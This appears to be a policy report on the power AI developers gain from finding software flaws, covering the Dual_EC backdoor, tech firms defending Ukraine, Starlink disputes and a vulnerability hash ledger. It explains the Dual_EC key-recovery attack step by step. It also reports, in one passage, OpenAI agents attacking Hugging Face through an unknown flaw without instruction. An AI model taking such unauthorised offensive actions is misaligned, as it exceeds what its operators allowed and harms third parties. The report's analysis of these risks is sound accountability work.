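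OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the government's say over the encryption findings, and the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected. This is some evidence that an agency with two missions can put defense first, although the weakness affected so many American systems that keeping it secret would have been unusually dangerous.

Even if a developer refused to cooperate, the NSA could run AI models itself to look for vulnerabilities, and a capable model might find the router flaw in an afternoon. In that case, withholding the report from the government would barely hinder the agency but could deprive the hospitals of an early warning.

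It matters whether the software's maker hears about a flaw before the government does, because once the maker has the report, it can start work on a patch, and the NSA can't count on the flaw staying open. OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee that the maker will hear first, since the company may sometimes tell CISA instead. A flaw that reaches the maker only through Gold Eagle could wait weeks or months for an analyst, and some officials might know of it all that time. An AI developer can avoid that wait by reporting to the maker directly and sending Gold Eagle a copy.

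## Secret government pressure on security companies: Dual_EC and Juniper

The US government influenced security companies before AI developers had lists of software flaws. RSA Security and Juniper Networks both put an NSA design called Dual_EC into their products, reportedly because the government paid for it or made it a condition of contracts. Dual_EC very probably contained a backdoor, a weakness created deliberately to allow access later. Intruders at Juniper then took over the weakness for their own use.

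### How Dual_EC works

Encryption depends on random numbers. A computer keeps some of them secret as keys and sends others openly as nonces, numbers used only once. It can collect only a little true randomness, so a random number generator stretches that into as many numbers as the computer needs. Because the generator follows fixed rules, anyone who learns its internal state can calculate every number it produces afterward, including the keys.

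Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, usually the 256-bit curve P-256. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, and x(…) means the first coordinate of the result. The secret state is a 256-bit number, *s*. At each step the generator calculates two things:

- The output is x(*s*Q) with the first 16 bits dropped.
- The next state is x(*s*P).

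Recovering *s* from the output is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve encryption. But suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q and sees one output that the computer has sent as a nonce.

1. The eavesdropper tries all 2^16 (65,536) possibilities for the missing bits. The right one gives the first coordinate of the point *s*Q, and the curve's equation gives the second, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference.
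2. Multiplying this point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.
3. The first coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state.
4. The eavesdropper runs the generator forward from each candidate state and keeps the one that matches whatever the computer sends next.

Whoever creates Q by multiplying P by a secret number can easily work out *d*, but anyone else would need a fast attack on the curve.

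Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests of this attack on software that protects web connections. The researchers didn't know *d* for the official points, so they substituted their own. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one version of RSA Security's software in at most three seconds, and one made with Microsoft's in between one and about three hours.

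### How the NSA's design became a standard

In 2003 the United States objected to a nearly finished international standard for random number generators and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. The international standards body adopted Dual_EC in 2005, and NIST approved it in June 2006 as one of four generators. NIST's documents didn't name the NSA as the designer.

In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey had asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the backdoor. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

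Two cryptographers at Certicom, a private company, had also discovered the attack by January 2005. They took part in the US standards discussions but apparently didn't report the attack to the group. Certicom sought patents on both exploiting the weakness and avoiding it.

The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". NIST then let users create their own points, but a product could get federal certification only if it used the NSA's.

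In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how the backdoor could work. Bruce Schneier advised people never to use Dual_EC, which was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST refused to withdraw the algorithm, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revived the issue in September 2013. The *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and that it had privately called its push for international adoption "a challenge in finesse". *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013) described a US program costing $250 million a year that worked covertly with technology companies to weaken their products.

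NIST immediately advised against using Dual_EC. In April 2014, it removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). One of its officials told Physics World that NIST hadn't known of a backdoor before the leaks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist on a panel that reviewed the episode, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to the NSA".

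Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual_EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what the NSA reportedly did at RSA Security.

### The $10 million contract

RSA Security sold BSafe, a software toolkit that other companies built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer*, reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the toolkit's default generator. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Menn's sources were two people familiar with the contract.

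In the 1990s, RSA had led the industry's campaign against an NSA plan for a government-readable encryption chip. But many of its top engineers had since left, and former employees said business leaders had handled the contract. Several people Menn interviewed thought officials had misled the company by presenting Dual_EC as an advance in security.

RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a generator it knew was flawed. In a statement quoted by Princeton CITP, RSA said it chose Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in improving encryption, and relied on NIST to judge the concerns raised in 2007. RSA declined to discuss its dealings with customers and didn't deny receiving the money, so the report and the denial could both be true.

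RSA's explanation for the years after 2007 is weaker. Certification was a reason to keep offering Dual_EC, but NIST never told anyone to make it the default. RSA left it as the default for six years after experts had shown how it could be used to spy on customers.

### How Juniper exposed its own customers

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links over the internet. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. This version used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q. In principle this was safe, because Dual_EC would only supply starting values for an older generator, X9.31, and outsiders would never see Dual_EC's output.

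Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that the safeguard had never worked (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018). Version 6.2 introduced five changes at once.

| Part of the system | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of starting values | The device's own randomness | Dual_EC | Introduced the weakness |
| How often X9.31 got new values | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | Dual_EC ran each time |
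| Counter that controlled X9.31 | Separate | Shared with the Dual_EC code | X9.31 never ran, so raw Dual_EC output came out |
| Length of each nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Showed an eavesdropper enough output to recover the state |
| When the device made nonces | As needed | In advance, usually before the keys | One recorded connection was often enough |

Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew *d*, and decrypted each of three test connections using only that connection's recorded traffic. The attack would have failed against some setups, such as older-style connections that also relied on a strong shared password.

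In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. They had to change little else besides the expected answer in a self-test. The device's output still looked random, so neither customers nor Juniper could have detected the switch by testing that output. Someone also added a master password that gave full control of the firewall.

After the Snowden leaks, Juniper assured customers in October 2013 that it used its own points for Dual_EC and processed the output with X9.31. By then both statements were wrong. On December 17, 2015, the company announced that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. It said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Fortune (2015). Juniper's first patch only restored the old Q. The company committed to removing Dual_EC only after the press had covered the researchers'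 findings.

### Who asked for Dual_EC, and who changed it

According to a 2020 Reuters report, Juniper told a security researcher in 2016 that it had added Dual_EC because of a "customer requirement". Sixteen members of Congress demanded an explanation in June 2020. Juniper replied that a foreign government was believed to be behind the hack, but that the company had never investigated why it installed Dual_EC.

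Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) identified the customer as the Defense Department. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Pentagon had made Dual_EC a condition of certain future contracts. Some engineers were worried, but the company went ahead because NIST had approved the design and the customer was important.

Bloomberg also reported that Juniper's investigators blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved and an internal document. China denies involvement in hacking. Juniper noticed in 2012 that hackers had stolen the ScreenOS source code, but thought they were stealing trade secrets. It did not notice when they returned to the server where it prepared new releases. Bloomberg dates the master password to 2014, but there is better evidence for an earlier date, because Checkoway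 and colleagues traced the password to a version released in April 2013.

Much of the story remains unproved. Nobody has published *d* for the NSA's points, although the memos, Johnson's email and the reported payment to RSA are strong evidence that the agency kept it. The evidence is weaker for Juniper, because it originally used a different Q. If Juniper had generated that point honestly and kept no secret, nobody could have exploited the weakness before 2012. Members of Congress asked the NSA in 2021 whether it had requested different points, according to the office of Rep. Stephen Lynch. NSA officials had earlier told Senator Ron Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC, but the agency later said it couldn't find the report.

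The changes in version 6.2 are suspicious because the attack depended on four of them. Each could still have been an ordinary engineering decision or mistake. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them. Nobody has publicly identified a customer whose traffic the intruders read, and Juniper warned that customers had no way to find out whether theirs had been read.

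### Early notice of Microsoft's flaws

A company can also help an intelligence agency without changing its product. In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about bugs before releasing fixes. Techdirt's *Microsoft Said To Give Zero Day Exploits To US Government* quotes passages from the report in which officials said that such warnings let the United States exploit software sold to foreign governments, and that Microsoft "doesn't ask and can't be told" how agencies use the information.

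Brewster's *Microsoft Gives Vulnerability Data To US Intelligence Before The Public* includes Microsoft's explanation. The company said it ran a program for governments alongside the one for security companies, and sent vulnerability details just before each monthly release, after finishing its engineering work. It said US agencies didn't receive them before the other governments in the program.

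Both accounts could be true, because a warning meant for defense can also help an attacker. Chaouki Bekrar, whose company VUPEN sold information about flaws, thought the details were enough for an agency to build an exploit. But the reports don't show that Microsoft delayed a fix, and a few days' notice is much less useful to spies than a flaw that stays unpatched for months.

### Why the pressure worked

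None of these accounts describes a legal order. The government reportedly used money at RSA and the promise of contracts at Juniper, and its influence over standards made both requests seem legitimate. RSA adopted Dual_EC before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited its early use inside the government to win that approval. RSA later defended itself by pointing to NIST, which had relied on the NSA.

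Secrecy kept these arrangements from people who might have objected and made them hard to correct afterward. A commission appointed by President Obama said the government should never weaken commercial products. The White House instead strengthened its review of newly discovered flaws, but Reuters reports that secret contracts for special access stayed outside that review. Former officials told Reuters that the NSA now has to weigh the possible fallout before seeking a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary takes it over.

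RSA lost credibility and customers. ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that at least nine speakers withdrew from RSA's annual conference. The government was exposed too, because its own agencies used Juniper's firewalls. Without Dual_EC, the intruders would probably have needed to make much larger changes to the code, and Juniper would have been more likely to notice them.

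The government could put the same kinds of pressure on an AI developer that has found a flaw in someone else's software, but it would be asking for much less. RSA and Juniper had to build something into their products, whereas the developer would only have to delay its report. The developer couldn't claim, as RSA did, that it didn't know about the flaw, because its own model would have found it.

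A delay would do less lasting damage than a backdoor, since the developer could end it at any time by sending the report. But more people could exploit the flaw in the meantime, because anyone who finds an ordinary software flaw can use it. Dual_EC was designed so that only someone who knew *d* could exploit it, and the intruders at Juniper had to break in and change Q to do so.

A delay in reporting a flaw would also be harder to prove. Outside researchers worked out what had happened at Juniper within days of its announcement because they could compare old and new versions of ScreenOS and see that Q had changed. Not reporting a flaw doesn't change the software, so the only evidence of a delay might be a date in the developer's private records.

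## Technology companies as cyber defenders of Ukraine

Other American technology companies used their products to defend Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022, whereas RSA and Juniper had weakened theirs. These companies saw some attacks before any government did and could often supply a fix. Their conduct shows what private firms may do in that position, although much of the evidence comes from the firms themselves.

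### The first hours

On February 23, 2022, hours before Russian troops crossed the border, Microsoft detected a new wiper, a program that erases the data on computers it infects, and named it FoxBlade. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that Russian military intelligence had launched FoxBlade against 19 government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Microsoft traced it to the group behind NotPetya.

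Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* and a *New York Times* account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *As Tanks Rolled Into Ukraine, So Did Malware* (2022) and by insideHPC, give the order of events:

1. Microsoft told Ukraine's top cyberdefense authority and advised it on how to stop the program.
2. Within three hours of the discovery, Microsoft updated its antivirus service to block FoxBlade.
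3. A Microsoft executive contacted Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber.
4. Neuberger asked Microsoft to warn Poland, the Baltic countries and other European nations, and made the introductions before midnight in Washington.

ESET, a Slovak security firm, also publicly reported the program that day, under another name, so Ukraine would probably have heard about it even if Microsoft had kept quiet.

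Microsoft could update its own antivirus service without anyone's permission. Ukraine later gave the company legal authority to remotely turn on a protective setting on devices throughout the government and the country, because sending staff to each organization would have been slow and possibly dangerous.

### Moving the government's records abroad

Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it on February 17, a week before the invasion. On the day of the invasion, an Amazon manager and Ukraine's ambassador in London listed the most important records, such as the population register and land titles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). That weekend, Amazon's suitcase-sized storage devices reached Ukraine through Poland.

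Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* reports that more than 10 million gigabytes of data were moved to the company's data centers, including records from 42 government authorities. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukraine's population, moved its operations there in less than 45 days. Microsoft helped transfer systems from 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies.

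By June 2022 Microsoft valued its free technology services for this move at $107 million, and all its aid to Ukraine, including help for refugees, at $239 million. The *Los Angeles Times* put the cost of Amazon's effort at about $75 million by December. These figures are hard to compare because a company can value free services at what they cost to provide or at what customers normally pay.

Google and ESET gave Ukrainian users free or additional security services, and Google gave some organizations cloud credits. Cloudflare moved encryption keys out of Ukraine and configured its servers there to stop working if disconnected, as Beecroft (2022) describes in *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*. Beecroft interviewed staff at several of the companies and found that the companies wanted to show off their products and protect their reputations, but also seemed committed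 to defending civilians. Taking sides was easy for Amazon because it had no business in Russia. Microsoft suspended new sales there in March 2022.

### How much the help mattered

Russia's cyberattacks did less damage than many experts had expected. Ukrainian officials told Beecroft that foreign help was vital in limiting the attacks and helped stop an attempt to disrupt the electrical grid.

The evidence that technology companies helped Ukraine is strongest for moving government data abroad. Russia aimed a missile attack at a government data center early in the war, but the copies in other countries were out of reach. The companies' effect on the war as a whole is much less certain.

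Ukraine had been preparing for Russian cyberattacks for years. Russian hackers had cut off electricity to parts of the country in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya attack followed in 2017. By 2022 no other country had as much experience of resisting such attacks and recovering from them. Beecroft cautions that this preparation was uneven, and the government's dependence on servers in its own buildings was a known weakness.

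Russia's own limits may have mattered more. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, concluded that Russia could sustain intense cyberattacks for only a few weeks. Missiles and shells did far more damage to the same kinds of targets. The number of destructive cyberattacks fell sharply within weeks. Defenses can make attacks fail but don't directly stop an enemy from launching them, so the fall suggests that Russia was running short of capacity or had changed its priorities. Russia may also have spared some networks to spy on them.

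The defenses were far from complete. By April 8, Microsoft had counted nearly 40 attacks that together permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems, according to a passage quoted by Schneier (2022) in *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine*. That month, two NATO intelligence officials argued that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far. More than a year and a half into the war, CNA (2023), an American research organization, found that experts still had no consensus on how to interpret the evidence.

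The companies' own accounts should be discounted somewhat. Bateman points out that they have a commercial incentive to portray their help as essential, and that Ukraine's government has reasons to sound upbeat to keep aid coming. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Amazon's decision had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy", but he was speaking at Amazon's conference, where, according to The Stack, the two sides signed a new agreement.

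*Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict* (Pell, 2022) describes how Microsoft became perhaps the main public source on attacks it was also fighting. A dozen experts criticized Microsoft's June report for giving too little evidence. In one passage, Microsoft claimed that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons to attack a nuclear power plant, but its evidence was that hackers had been inside the power company's network the day before. Microsoft also conceded that it couldn't evaluate the broader strategic impact of Russia's cyber efforts.

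### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian troops use it to communicate and control drones, so SpaceX's decisions about where the service works can directly affect a battle.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in Crimea, and Elon Musk refused its urgent request to extend Starlink coverage near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but Isaacson soon corrected this, as it had never been on. Musk said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later added that US sanctions had barred service in Crimea, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to provide it.

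The correction matters because refusing to help with an attack is different from sabotaging one. But in both versions, a company executive made a decision that could determine whether a military operation succeeded.

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025, citing three people who said Musk had ordered an engineer to cut existing coverage around Kherson in September 2022, as Ukraine was trying to retake the region (Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025)). Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* quotes a Ukrainian military official as saying that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the outage. Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine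 Counteroffensive*. Ukrainian officers could confirm that they had lost service, but not who had ordered it.

### What a Pentagon contract changed

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, but disputes over who controlled the service continued. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine didn't accept a deal on its minerals. Musk denied it. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned the system off, then promised that he never would.

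Musk's restrictions have also helped Ukraine. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked unauthorized terminals, which Russian forces had been using. PBS's *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* attributes the early success of Ukraine's medium-range drone strikes that year mainly to satellite access.

The worst dispute came in October 2026, over Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which the US government buys for Ukraine. Ukrainian drones using it suddenly lost their connection when flying at high speed. This hampered strikes and air defenses, according to Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). Ukrainian officials said they had no warning. President Zelensky announced on October 24 that the service again worked at the speeds Ukraine needed, but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) cites other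 Ukrainian sources who said a limit of 100 miles per hour remained.

Musk said that SpaceX had limited the civilian service because Ukraine had used it for offensive drone strikes, in breach of the terms. A Ukrainian defense adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, replied that such use was physically impossible. The civilian service already had a speed limit of 43 to 56 miles per hour in Ukraine and didn't work in Russia, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). Musk also said the terms allowed "civilian or defensive use", but they exclude defensive as well as offensive weapons.

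Musk maintained that the US government controlled any changes to Starshield. Sources cited in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) agreed. President Trump denied making the decision, Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, and the defense secretary pointed to Starshield's "terms of service" (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*).

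The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the Starlink disruptions, calling them a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026). Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on November 20 that the contract gave SpaceX no right to change the service on its own. He asked who had ordered the change and said the company had given his staff no substantive answer to earlier requests.

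If the White House gave the order, the contract moved the decision from a company to a foreign government without giving Ukraine any more control. If SpaceX acted alone, even its largest government customer couldn't rely on the contract. Cook (2026) notes in *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* that Ukraine has no real alternative to the two services, so it had little choice in either case.

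### Whether the companies become lawful targets

Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an army may attack an object if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A satellite network that guides attack drones could meet that test, but a data center that stores only school and land records should not. If the data center also runs a defense ministry's systems, it may be a lawful target, though the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians.

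The companies' employees are civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, such as weakening an enemy's military operations. It must cause the harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. An engineer who updates antivirus software for customers worldwide probably doesn't meet these conditions, but one who adjusts satellite coverage for a particular strike might. Lawyers disagree about whether defending an army's network during a battle counts as direct participation.

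In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Russia's military intelligence agency had already disrupted Viasat, an American satellite network that Ukraine used, an hour before the invasion. Customers in several other European countries also lost their connections. A data center in Poland or Ireland has another protection, because bombing it would be an attack on a country that isn't fighting.

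### When help ends, and who gets it

Companies have no general duty to help a country under attack, so without a contract they can stop helping at any time. In autumn 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the next year. Musk then said the company would keep paying. No other company made such a threat publicly, but Beecroft expected them to need some payment eventually. Aspen Digital's *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (2025) reports that fatigue and tight budgets had slowed foreign help with cyber defense by 2025. The US government contributed more than $82 million over two years, according to The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*.

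Few other countries could expect as much help. Ukraine's government was already a Microsoft customer, the Western public sympathized strongly with it, and the companies' home governments wanted it to win. Bateman asks whether Western companies would be as willing to defend Taiwan, where they would risk far more business in China and might be unable to bring in equipment. A poor country fighting a neighbor few Americans had heard of would have even less to offer the companies. A neutral country might not want the help, because its safety would then depend on what Beecroft calls "a handful of boardrooms in America".

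A country can prepare for war by paying for backups abroad, and Amazon reported that governments in East Asia were interested in doing so. A backup contract protects records and services, but it doesn't oblige the company to help fight off an attack.

### How an undisclosed flaw differs from an attack

An AI developer may learn of a danger before any government does and have to choose whom to warn first, as Microsoft did in 2022. Microsoft told Ukraine before it called the White House, which delayed the warning to its home government by only a few hours. Like Microsoft, the developer may also be the main source on how serious the danger was and how much its help achieved.

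Microsoft could block the FoxBlade malware on its customers' machines within hours, whereas an AI developer that finds a flaw must usually wait for the software's maintainer to patch it. FoxBlade's victims would also have noticed the attack soon, but a flaw that nobody has used leaves no sign. Microsoft's Brad Smith once criticized the US government for keeping zero-days to itself, and an AI developer that delays reporting a flaw leaves defenders just as unprotected.

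Control of Starlink also lasts longer than control of a software flaw, which can end when someone else reports or rediscovers the flaw. SpaceX can change the service at any time, and Ukraine can't replace it. Access to a model that finds flaws is much more like Starlink. The developer can limit a customer's access without warning, even if the customer has come to depend on it, and a government can order the developer to do so, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

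## What power the knowledge gives a company, and what can check it

An AI developer could use its knowledge of flaws in other people's software to set other companies' repair schedules, sell protection, bargain with governments, move markets, or secretly attack and threaten people. The evidence is good for the first use and gets weaker down the list.

### Setting other companies' repair schedules

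A vendor normally decides which of its bugs to fix first, but a disclosure deadline forces it to either put the reported flaw ahead of other work or leave its users exposed. Microsoft tends to finish Windows fixes close to Project Zero's deadline, which suggests that deadlines affect what vendors fix first. Anthropic cut its own deadline for serious flaws to 30 days without needing anyone's permission, and it was sending maintainers about 21 reports a day, so it influences how maintainers of hundreds of projects spend their time.

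The developer also chooses where to search. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, argues that Anthropic alone decides which critical infrastructure gets defended first. If the company misses a flaw in software that runs a hospital, the harm will fall on "people who never had a say". Another version of the essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), adds that fifty chosen companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community.

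But a maintainer can ignore a deadline, and Anthropic let some of its deadlines pass for months without publishing. Any researcher who finds a flaw can set a deadline, and users benefit when vendors fix real flaws quickly. The number of reports has grown, however. A volunteer can fit one urgent report around other work, but with a hundred, they end up working to a schedule someone else set.

### Selling protection

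A company that keeps finding flaws in other people's software can use those findings to advertise a product that finds flaws. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was warning banks about AI-powered attacks while selling them AI products. Anthropic launched tools for financial firms the day after announcing a $1.5 billion joint venture with Wall Street investors.

Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* that more than 100 organizations signed an open letter in August 2026 urging everyone to make cybersecurity an immediate priority. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic and security companies such as CrowdStrike, all of which would gain customers if people followed the advice. The advice may still be right, and the signers also asked AI developers to fund and support organizations that can't afford much security.

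There is no public evidence that a developer has withheld a vulnerability report until the victim paid, as a protection racket would require. Anthropic reports open-source flaws for free and supplies a patch where it can.

Early access to models is a more realistic worry. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that a developer can distort competition by privately choosing who gets its strongest models first. A bank with access could find flaws in its own software months before a rival bank, and the rival wouldn't know whether Anthropic had left it out because of its risk profile or its lack of connections. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, noted that Project Glasswing's "elite and limited commercial consortium" left out OpenAI.

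This advantage shrinks as more companies get access. OpenAI was already preparing to offer a similar model to a few companies when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic expanded the group of vetted security professionals who could use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

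### Bargaining with governments

Officials who need a company's help to protect their own systems have a reason to treat it leniently. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in April 2026, argued that the US government had become dependent on a company it was openly in dispute with. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits that description, since the government kept using Mythos throughout.

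But a company that can quickly lose its sales is in a poor position to make demands. In June, the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer. That month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers after two White House offices asked it to restrict the release.

Officials mostly wanted Anthropic's model, which they could use on their own systems, rather than its list of flaws in open-source projects. The encryption findings are a better example of knowledge that gave developers influence, because the companies discussed with officials what to tell the public and when. Nobody has shown that either company asked for a contract or a lighter rule in return. If one did, the exchange could be hard to recognize. A company that always briefs officials first will probably earn some goodwill without asking for it.

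### Moving markets

A developer that knows of a serious weakness can influence when investors learn about it. It could hurt a competitor without trading any shares, for example by announcing a flaw in the competitor's product in the week it launches. Prices respond to such news, as the falls in St. Jude's shares and in bitcoin showed.

The bitcoin case also shows that the developers had little control, since the NSA issued its warning sooner than they expected. A company can surprise the market with a given flaw only once, and trading on the news leaves records that investigators can find.

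### Covert use and threats

Nobody has shown that an AI developer deliberately used a flaw from its list to break into a system. But the ability exists, since OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in their attack on Hugging Face without anyone telling them to attack. A company could use it to read a competitor's code or a regulator's email.

A developer that used an undisclosed vulnerability to hack someone would be committing a crime, and customers who trust it with their own code would leave if they found out. Openly threatening to use the vulnerability would be even more foolish, because the threat would give the target evidence for prosecutors and a reason to search for the flaw, perhaps with a rival's model.

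An unspoken threat is harder to rule out. A vendor that knows a developer has found unreported flaws in its product might hesitate to sue the developer or criticize it in public, even if the developer never mentions the flaws. There is no documented case of this either, but the vendor would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Whether the power lasts

Knowing about a single flaw gives a company little power, because the knowledge loses much of its value once the maintainer releases a patch. But a developer with a strong model can find new flaws to replace the ones it loses. Suppose it confirms *a* new flaws per year and reports none of them, while others rediscover each one at a rate of *r* per year. The number that only the developer knows about then settles at *a*/*r*, where rediscoveries offset new finds.

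Outside firms confirmed about 26 of Anthropic's findings a day between May and November, a rate of roughly 9,500 a year. At ten times the rediscovery rates that researchers measured in 2017, *r* would be between 0.59 and 2.2. A company that found flaws at that pace and kept silent would end up with about 4,300 to 16,000 that nobody else knew of. The true number would be lower, because many confirmed findings are duplicates and the easy flaws would run out, but fast rediscovery alone wouldn't eliminate the company's secret stock.

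The power therefore comes more from the model than from the list of vulnerabilities, and it lasts about as long as the model's lead. That lead may be short. *Policy Pulse* reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found two zero-days on its own during testing, and *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* saw no reason to believe that Anthropic's model was unique. Competition among developers makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it doesn't help much if they all keep the same kinds of secrets.

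Employees are another limit on abuse. A plan to exploit the list would probably need engineers and managers, any of whom could talk to a reporter. Delaying one vulnerability report takes far fewer people, and they may not think it's wrong.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune (2026) he was struck by how much everyone relies on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, so that every defender could use it. That would have ended the company's special position, but it would also have given attackers the model when over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were unpatched.

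Iwry's concern is justified even if developers never coerce anyone. They already have a lot of influence over which flaws get fixed and who gets protected first, and the people affected have no formal way to object.

### What the hash ledger proves

Anthropic's public ledger of findings had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Each entry is a hash, a 512-bit string that the mathematical function SHA-3-512 calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash.

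In the document behind each entry, Anthropic describes one finding, including the project, the bug's location, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. Suppose a company finds five flaws on March 1 and handles each one differently.

| Flaw | What the company does | What outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lists the hash on March 1 and publishes the same document on May 1 | The hashes match, so the company had this document by March 1 |
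| B | Lists the hash, then changes "critical" to "low" before publishing | The hashes differ, so somebody altered the document |
| C | Lists the hash but never tells the maintainer | The company is still holding a finding, but they can't tell what it is |
| D | Lists the hash, then withdraws the entry | An entry existed, but its contents stay secret |
| E | Lists nothing | Nothing |

The match for flaw A is very strong evidence because, to cheat, the company would have to prepare two different documents with the same hash, which would take about 2^256 attempts by the best known general method. The detail in the document also protects the secret. If the company hashed only the project's name, anyone could hash the names of popular projects until one matched.

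The date is less reliable, because Anthropic supplies it. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the day somebody first saved a copy of the ledger containing its hash. An independent archive could fix this at almost no cost by saving copies regularly.

Entries like D are common. Subtracting the 5,087 reported findings and the 193 unreported ones from the total leaves about 2,070 entries, most of them presumably duplicates or withdrawn. The explanation is probably innocent, but outsiders can't read an entry that the company withdrew before publishing the details, so they have to trust the company.

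The basic weakness of a ledger of hashes is that it can't prove nothing is missing. Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or plans to report, so at least 30,600 of its 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities have no entry. In June, Garrity noticed that the ledger didn't include the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had publicized in April. The company has since added it. The omission was probably a mistake, but Garrity could spot it only because the flaw was already public.

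### Outside firms and embedded evaluators

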